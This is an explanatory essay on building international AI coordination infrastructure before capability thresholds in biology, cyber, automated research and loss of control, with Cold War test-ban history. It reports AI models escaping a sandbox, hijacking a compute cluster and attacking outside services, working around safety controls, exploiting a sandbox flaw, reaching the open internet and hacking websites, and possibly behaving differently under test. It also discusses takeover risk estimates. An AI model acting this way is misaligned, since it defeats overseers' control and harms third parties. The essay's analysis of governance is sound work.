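# International coordination on advanced AI: what must be built before critical capability thresholds

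## What is AI coordination infrastructure, and which thresholds must it precede?

AI coordination infrastructure is the set of systems that would let states act together on advanced artificial intelligence. It consists of channels for sharing information, methods of checking compliance, agreed rules with triggers, institutions to run them, and domestic laws that let each government carry out its commitments. In 2026, most of it exists only as proposals. The case for building it is that AI systems could destabilise relations between states. One state might gain such an advantage from them, or come to fear a rival's advantage so much, that restraint and peace become harder to maintain. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which agreed precautions or limits should begin to apply. The infrastructure would do the most good if it were in place before AI systems reached these thresholds,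 though for some of them it is already late.

### The five parts

Information channels carry facts and warnings between governments. The United States and China have an AI dialogue, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using it to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth. An incident channel would have a narrower use, as a standing line on which one government could tell another that an AI system had escaped its operators or attacked something abroad.

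Verification means checking that a party keeps to agreed rules rather than trusting its word. IFP wants American government and industry to build a "fully verifiable data center". Data centres house AI chips, and in this one outsiders could confirm what the chips were doing.

Rules need defined triggers so that people know when they apply. IFP sketches a scheme in which a government identifies the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and sets a threshold for them. If a developer exceeds the threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff to making AI safer or spreading the use of existing AI.

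Institutions must do the testing and maintain the expertise. The American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that IFP says should receive at least $84 million a year.

A government that has promised its partners to hold back a dangerous model needs the domestic legal power to order a private company to withhold it. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such a power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models (the most capable of their day) to aircraft, and argues that the government should be able to block the release of one that outside testers find unacceptably risky. The state laws Anthropic had previously supported, in California, New York and Illinois, dealt with transparency.

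### Training, compute and weights

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The computer repeatedly makes a prediction or attempts a task, measures how far it fell short, and adjusts the weights slightly. Compute means the chips and the operations they perform, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

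Training an advanced AI model takes so many chips that a foreign government has some hope of noticing them. A June legislative proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would place duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who also earn or spend above certain sums. A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about a month. That many chips fill a building and use as much electricity as a small town.

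The finished weights, by contrast, are a file. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and remove its safeguards. No government can then recall it. A thief who copies unpublished weights gets the same benefit without the month of computing.

Automated AI research is when AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. IFP divides that work into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and "research taste" (the ability to tell which experiments are worth running). There is clearer evidence of fast progress in software engineering than in research taste.

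### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Amodei names four areas in which a government should have models tested: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The large developers' own safety frameworks cover the same subjects but group them differently. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels. These frameworks are promises that companies make about their own conduct, and no state has signed them.

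Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts a team now needs to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's thresholds are roughly similar. A model reaches High if it gives novices real help with known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human. Google DeepMind's threshold is whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

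An unfamiliar outbreak would endanger relations between states as well as lives, because its source is hard to identify. A government may spend months unable to tell whether it came from nature, an accident, a terrorist cell or a rival's laboratory, and it will have to act in the meantime. A model past CB-2 would also give countries that lack specialists the expertise for a weapons programme. Their neighbours would have to guess at what they were doing, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. IFP adds that attack may outrun defence in some fields, because a model can acquire a new skill faster than anyone can develop a countermeasure.

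Developers already act as if models had crossed the lower line. OpenAI has applied its High safeguards in biology since July 2025. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September with a report on its testing, *System Card* (2026). In it, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it cannot say with full confidence that it does. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten.

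Several safeguards follow from the CB-1 judgement. Classifiers, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, block dangerous requests. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways round them, and guards the weights against theft. It also releases the same model to everyone as Fable, with strict safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos, with looser ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because they stopped too much harmless work, but kept blocking virology and toxicology requests.

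Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. None of the experts it has recruited has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist, and they found that Mythos 5.1 produced few new ideas and made errors that take expertise to catch. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card, in which graders estimated that the work teams submitted after a 16-hour exercise would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for a slightly earlier model. However, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion but asks what number would have counted as crossing the threshold.

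According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also changed the wording of its threshold for novel weapons, from a model that could "significantly help" threat actors to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In the same risk report, the company conceded that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift. Under the old wording, that comes close to saying the threshold has been crossed. There is a decent argument for the new wording, since expertise is probably the main obstacle, but a foreign government would notice that Anthropic changed the threshold as its models approached it.

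### Large-scale cyberattack

States already break into each other's networks and tolerate a good deal of it. A sudden change in who can find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in, and how quickly they can do so could upset this arrangement. A state with early access to a much better tool can repair its own systems while everyone else's stay open. Its rivals cannot easily tell whether an intruder in a power grid or military network is spying or preparing an attack, and in a crisis they may assume the latter. Even a cautious release creates this kind of imbalance. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave the version without the relevant safeguards only to a small number of trusted partners. This was a sensible protection against criminals, but it left governments without access wondering what those partners could now do. Amodei concluded from an earlier Mythos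 model that AI systems had become tools of "national strategic consequence".

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if it removes a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations, either by automating end-to-end attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model at the Critical level could do this against many hardened, critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind again asks whether a model adds to harm at a severe scale. Anthropic has no equivalent cyber threshold for catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd but grants the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own.

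In practice Anthropic behaves as if it had a threshold. It described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model to date in cyber operations, and the classifiers it put on the public version also block some harmless requests. Users at every level may look for vulnerabilities in source code. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported scores at least as high and "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better still at finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI first gave a model its High cybersecurity rating in February 2026. So the first precautions are in force for cyberattack too, and each company chose its own.

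### Automated AI research

The threshold for automating research has the most direct bearing on the balance of power between states. Anthropic's definition covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt "the global balance of power". Its examples include weapons development and AI itself. OpenAI has two levels for AI research. A model reaches High if it is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it fully automates the research, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for AI progress well above its historical rate and another for a system that could replace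 any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

Rivals would care because automation could quickly widen a small lead. Suppose one country leads another by six months. If both advance at the same speed, the gap stays at six months. If the leader's AI systems double its speed, then after a year the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the follower one, so the gap has grown to eighteen months. If the leader's advantage keeps speeding up its progress, the follower may never catch up, and it can foresee this. It then has a motive to race, steal or sabotage while it still can. The leader may reason in the same way about a follower that seems about to automate first.

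Through 2026 Anthropic has said that its models are below the line. It explained in September that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. Between August and October METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that, tentatively, 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI assistance. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just under Anthropic's line. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when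 models from other laboratories are included. IFP notes that Epoch AI, a research group with its own benchmarks, had seen no recent acceleration as of August.

Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed" that factor. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days after that review appeared, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the threshold had not been crossed, a judgement Mowshowitz rejects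 outright.

Based on tests in September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's definition covers both acceleration and replacement, and its models are at the threshold for acceleration but below the one for replacement.

The legal power described earlier also has a gap here, because a government that can only block a model's release cannot control one that the company keeps for internal use. Automated research would be done with models of this kind. Mowshowitz describes one at Anthropic, an unnamed "Model 2", which scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers. The released Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

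### Escape from human control

Anthropic's definition here depends as much on the model's situation as on its skill. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Such a system might take an irreversible step that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Google DeepMind asks whether a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that nobody could rule out the model undermining human control. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no High or Critical level for this risk, but lists abilities such as self-replication, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as subjects for research.

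By July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models had worked together to break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test software. IFP reports that they then took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

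In such an event, a ministry in Beijing or Delhi would see a coordinated attack arriving from American servers. The American government might truthfully reply that nobody ordered it, but the ministry would have no means of checking. If the two governments had never agreed on who calls whom, or what evidence the caller should offer, the ministry would have good reason to treat the attack as deliberate.

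Anthropic accepts that its definition applies to Mythos 5.1. The argument for releasing the model anyway is that the risk is low, because the model shows no sign of pursuing its own aims and monitoring would probably catch it if it did. In August the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than one in ten thousand completions, apparently to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw it use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape.

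The value of the monitoring is disputed. Mowshowitz notes that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that three of these cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

### Why a threshold is a judgement

When a model crosses CB-2, the only immediate sign will be a conclusion that a company reaches internally from mixed evidence. Other countries will have no immediate external signal comparable to the seismic waves they can record from a nuclear test.

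Some of that evidence understates what a model can do. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so Anthropic runs many of these tests on a version without that training, though even this version sometimes refuses. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Tests also stop measuring improvement once models score near the top, and The Next Web reports that this has happened to Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research.

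Other evidence may overstate a model's capabilities. Anthropic intends to drop its DNA-screening test because a high score might not correspond to anything that would work in a laboratory. Expert ratings can also be inconclusive. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a zero.

AI capabilities also develop unevenly. In one exercise, Anthropic paired each of several PhD biologists with an expert in using language models and had them plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The best team of generalists beat a team of plant specialists on every measure, but the specialists spotted a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. The model can therefore substitute for scarce expertise on most of the task, but the rest may determine whether a weapon works.

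Counting compute avoids some of these problems because compute can be measured. But a compute limit is only a proxy for danger, and Anthropic expects that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so a threshold based on capabilities might later make more sense. Someone would then have to judge whether a model had crossed it. At present the developer makes that judgement, often with a release pending, and outsiders see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A rival government would expect to see even less than METR's readers did, and would be more suspicious.

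States that set up channels and checks only after a crossing is announced will therefore depend on a private judgment that other experts dispute and that may come after the threshold has been crossed. It would be safer to aim to have the channels and checks in place by the early warning stage. On METR's reading, one company may have passed that stage for automated AI research by July 2026.

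## Why build it before there is an agreement?

Although a treaty defines what inspectors inspect, there is an argument for building the inspection machinery before governments agree on one. Some of the work takes a fixed amount of time, however much money is spent on it. No company or state will hold back for long unless it can tell that its rivals are holding back too. And evidence alarming enough to make governments want an agreement may arrive only months before the danger does. If they wait for that evidence before they start building, they will finish too late.

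### Work that money cannot hurry

Suppose a project contains 24 months of work that can be divided among teams and 12 months of steps that must happen in sequence. One team would need 36 months, four teams would need 18, and a thousand teams would still need just over 12.

Many steps in developing verification must happen in sequence. Testers cannot attack a monitoring device until engineers have built a prototype, and the engineers cannot fix its weaknesses until the testers have found them. IFP expects a fully verifiable data centre to require a series of pilot projects. A rival government will then want to repeat the attacks with its own people, since it has no reason to accept American results. Experienced staff are also scarce. By what IFP calls an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification for AI.

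AI might shorten some of this by writing a device's software or searching its design for flaws. It would do less to speed up a vote in a legislature or persuade a suspicious general staff. A state might also reasonably distrust a device that its rival's AI had designed.

### Why nobody brakes alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race. Each does best if it races while the other slows, and worst if it slows while the other races. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that both slowed down.

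Competition discourages companies from pausing long enough to lose their position, but a company will stop briefly when its own system has frightened it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that the break-out by his company's models in July had forced OpenAI to pause training.

Some people in the industry may also prefer slowing together to winning. For them the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side would gladly slow if the other did, and races only out of fear. Both in this game and in a prisoner's dilemma, governments need to build a reliable way to check whether the other side has slowed. That is enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty, because a party that knows its rival has slowed is still tempted to race.

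### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government support international work on technical and governance methods for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of capabilities.

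The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. The signatories were a small minority, but many of them were senior. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

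The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development, not for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A CNN story from the next day, ABC30's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented their request as a call for the slowdown itself.

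The request was narrow enough that people could sign it for very different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, mainly wanted shared awareness that coordination might become necessary, and hoped that the labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government did. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that insiders want the option, but poor evidence that they agree on when to use it.

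### How soon might the thresholds come?

Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation on its own. Both have inside knowledge and commercial reasons to sound confident. In a simple model from METR, the testing organisation, current trends continue and AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP, which collects these forecasts, adds that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, because chips are limited or each further discovery takes more effort.

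The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its forecast dates several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made few changes to the forecasts and reported that the group felt somewhat more confident.

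Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

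The forecasters changed their minds mainly because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman researcher would arrive. Projecting the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

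The February date deserves the least weight. If a model gave an event less than a 4 per cent chance and the event happened, the model may be wrong, and the forecasters could not settle on an explanation for its failure. The revision also depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters' earlier record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75. They had therefore overestimated the pace of progress before underestimating it in August.

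In under three months, professional AI forecasters moved their central estimate about a year earlier. For planning, the size of that shift may matter more than the new date. A government that waits until such forecasters agree could have less than a year left.

Paul Christiano's warning came the same month. He helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. On 9 November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in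 which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and anyone who wants to stop them, even a president, is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10 per cent. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he puts the risk of a takeover within three years near 50 per cent if the laboratories take no proactive steps. These are one expert's judgements, and they are not based on a calculation that others could check.

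He expects that slowing down in the middle of a rapid advance would have serious drawbacks, because the laboratories guard their secrets too poorly. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, somebody might steal the system or the method for making it, and the company's restraint would achieve little. He also doubts that the people in charge would notice in time that things were going wrong. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he goes further than the July letter, saying of the laboratories' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

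Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a quite different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

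They also doubt that today's progress amounts to automated research. AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, and they see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This does not contradict METR, which estimated how fast Anthropic is progressing with AI's help, not whether AI can do open-ended research unaided. The crux is whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to deciding which experiments are worth running, and nobody has yet shown this either way.

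Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right, that is not much of a reason to wait. The thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattack do not depend on automated research, and companies already apply precautions for both. If institutions change slowly, an inspectorate will also take a long time to build. Their view does affect what governments should spend money on. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, to become central. On that view, hardening hospitals and power grids should come before tools for a pause.

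### What an option is worth

Someone who thinks a pause is unnecessary today can still have good reason to pay for the ability to pause AI development later. Economists call this an option, and it is valuable because it lets people wait for more information before deciding whether to pause.

IFP's proposals give a rough idea of the cost of preparing: $84 million a year for the American testing body, tens of millions for a cluster of chips for testing verification devices, and up to $345 million for a large secure data centre. Three years of the testing body plus the other two items come to around $650 million, which this example rounds up to $1 billion. The other figures are invented. The example assumes a 10 per cent chance that automated research proves dangerous, in which case a pause averts a loss of $1,000 billion. A pause costs $200 billion in delayed benefits, whether or not the danger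 is real.

If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, pausing today is worth 0.10 × 1,000 − 200 = −100 compared with carrying on. Preparing now, and pausing only if the danger proves real, is worth 0.10 × (1,000 − 200) − 1 = 79. If the tools are useless half the time, and nobody pauses in those cases, the value falls to 0.10 × 0.5 × 800 − 1 = 39. If the chance of danger is also only 1 per cent, the value is still 3.

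The example optimistically assumes that clear evidence arrives before the decision. If only half of the dangerous cases gave clear warning, the benefit would halve again. If warning never came in time, the option would be worthless, and governments would have to choose between pausing now and taking the risk. This is roughly where Christiano and Lifland and colleagues disagree with those who want only to prepare.

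### Objections

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that steering it is slow and expensive. Nobody yet knows which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and IFP itself lists what to pace as an open question, so it is hard to see how anyone could build a system for limiting them.

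Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and much of the groundwork fits that advice. A communication line between two capitals or a staff of competent testers would be useful under almost any rules. Chip-based verification is riskier because it assumes that dangerous work will keep requiring many chips. IFP thinks training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, well under the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's legislative proposal. Equipment that monitors only the largest sites could be out of date soon after installation.

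Early rules could also lock in early mistakes, because companies and officials organise themselves around a number in a draft and then resist changing it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed the July letter but hoped that the new governance tools would not become sprawling, The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's report, even Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that badly made regulation could do. Giving the rules expiry dates would help, as would keeping the first ones as drafts.

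But governments without a plan also make early rules. In the summer of 2026, as Nolan describes, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others with few rules or explanations. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres, and fourteen states are considering moratoria. A ban on data centres limits a hospital's use of AI as much as it limits a dangerous experiment. If the realistic alternative to a carefully considered draft is a hasty ban, the danger of lock-in is a reason to prepare.

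The fear of surveillance is harder to answer. If a register of every advanced chip were linked to devices that report what each chip is running, a government could use it to watch its own citizens or to cripple a company it disliked. IFP recommends a chip registry and wants intelligence agencies to track foreign compute with intercepts, informants and satellites. Mowshowitz is too quick to dismiss the people who cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork.

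Part of the answer is to develop methods that would reveal whether a party had kept to an agreement and almost nothing else. Researchers are working on such methods, but none is mature. Without them, states would have to fall back on large-scale inspections, so opponents of surveillance have reason to want the research done early. These methods would not address the registry or the spying, for which the only safeguards are legal limits on who holds the information and what they may do with it. Doing nothing would not keep power dispersed either, because a company that automated its own research might come to hold models far more capable than any the public could use.

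Another objection is that having the means to pause could make a pause more likely, and a needless one would delay cures and economic growth. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed the letter anyway because he preferred a plan to panic. In the worked example, with a 10 per cent chance of danger, each percentage point that preparation adds to the chance of a mistaken pause reduces its value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.8. Preparation is worth 39 in that case, so it would stop being worthwhile only if it raised that chance by about 22 points, which leaves a comfortable margin. With a 1 per cent chance of danger, preparation is worth only 3, and an increase of about 1.5 points would cancel that. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can therefore consistently oppose preparing at all. For everyone else, the quality of the tools matters a good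 deal. IFP warns that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because states would have no way to check a narrower limit.

The last objection comes from people who want more than preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, calls the July letter "softpedaling". A company can endorse tools for slowing down some day and carry on at full speed without embarrassment, because the letter contains no date, budget or test of success. Mowshowitz defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures, and it may have been. But Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. If their dates are correct, any tool that needs more than a year of sequential work will probably not be ready before the threshold for automated research,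 and a programme made up only of such tools would amount to delay.

Preparation and restraint are compatible, though, and even a short pause would give the builders more time. Governments could also make delay harder to hide by publishing a date by which each tool must work and deciding beforehand what they will do if a tool is late.

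## How did earlier treaties get their verification and crisis channels?

The United States and the Soviet Union spent most of the Cold War working out how to check on each other and talk in an emergency. Their record gives some idea of what early preparation requires and achieves. The two governments could start using existing tools within months of agreeing to. Filling gaps in the science took about ten years, and a comprehensive agreement took far longer. The earliest proposal, made when only one country had the bomb, was never adopted.

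### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American government study published that March, had laid some of the technical groundwork. Under the plan, an international authority would manage dangerous activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect for secret ones. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

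Days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. According to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets rejected Baruch's plan as a ploy to cement American nuclear dominance. The objection had some merit, because the plan would have required them to admit inspectors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. The Americans would not disarm on a promise alone. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

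The Baruch Plan came early enough, but it lacked a sequence of steps in which neither side had to go first on trust. The same dispute arose a decade later over nuclear testing. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the Soviet Union at first wanted a ban before any control system, because it thought inspection without a treaty would help American spies. The United States wanted the controls first. Anyone who now offers a rival a ready-made inspection system should expect the same suspicion.

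### Test bans

On 1 July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva, at what became known as the Conference of Experts, to work out whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. Underground tests were hard to identify because a deeply buried explosion may produce only a tremor, as an earthquake does, whereas an explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris. The experts accepted only one way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant seismic station, while an earthquake first moves it down at some of them. The experts had signals from only one contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

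Western scientists calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet side proposed about 100. They settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which would work reasonably well down to five kilotons. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, also records that the Soviet side made a large concession by agreeing that Soviet aircraft could collect air samples over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board. The conference lasted just over seven weeks and did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

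Further research then made agreement harder. American tests that October suggested the proposed network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat. Verification systems have to be checked for weaknesses, but here the search damaged the talks, and some of the alarming numbers were wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure was about zero.

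The United States responded with Project Vela, a research programme begun in 1959 on detecting nuclear explosions. The government had been giving American seismology about $0.7 million a year. An expert panel recommended about $18 million, and the government spent it, partly on some 125 standard recording stations around the world. Vela also produced satellites for detecting explosions in space. Sandia Lab News (2023) dates the first launch to 16 October 1963, ten weeks after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

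The three powers had stopped testing while they negotiated, with no system for checking on one another. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 with its largest test series yet. An American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The American weapons laboratories were unprepared because officials had not even let them buy cable, in case the purchase suggested plans to resume testing.

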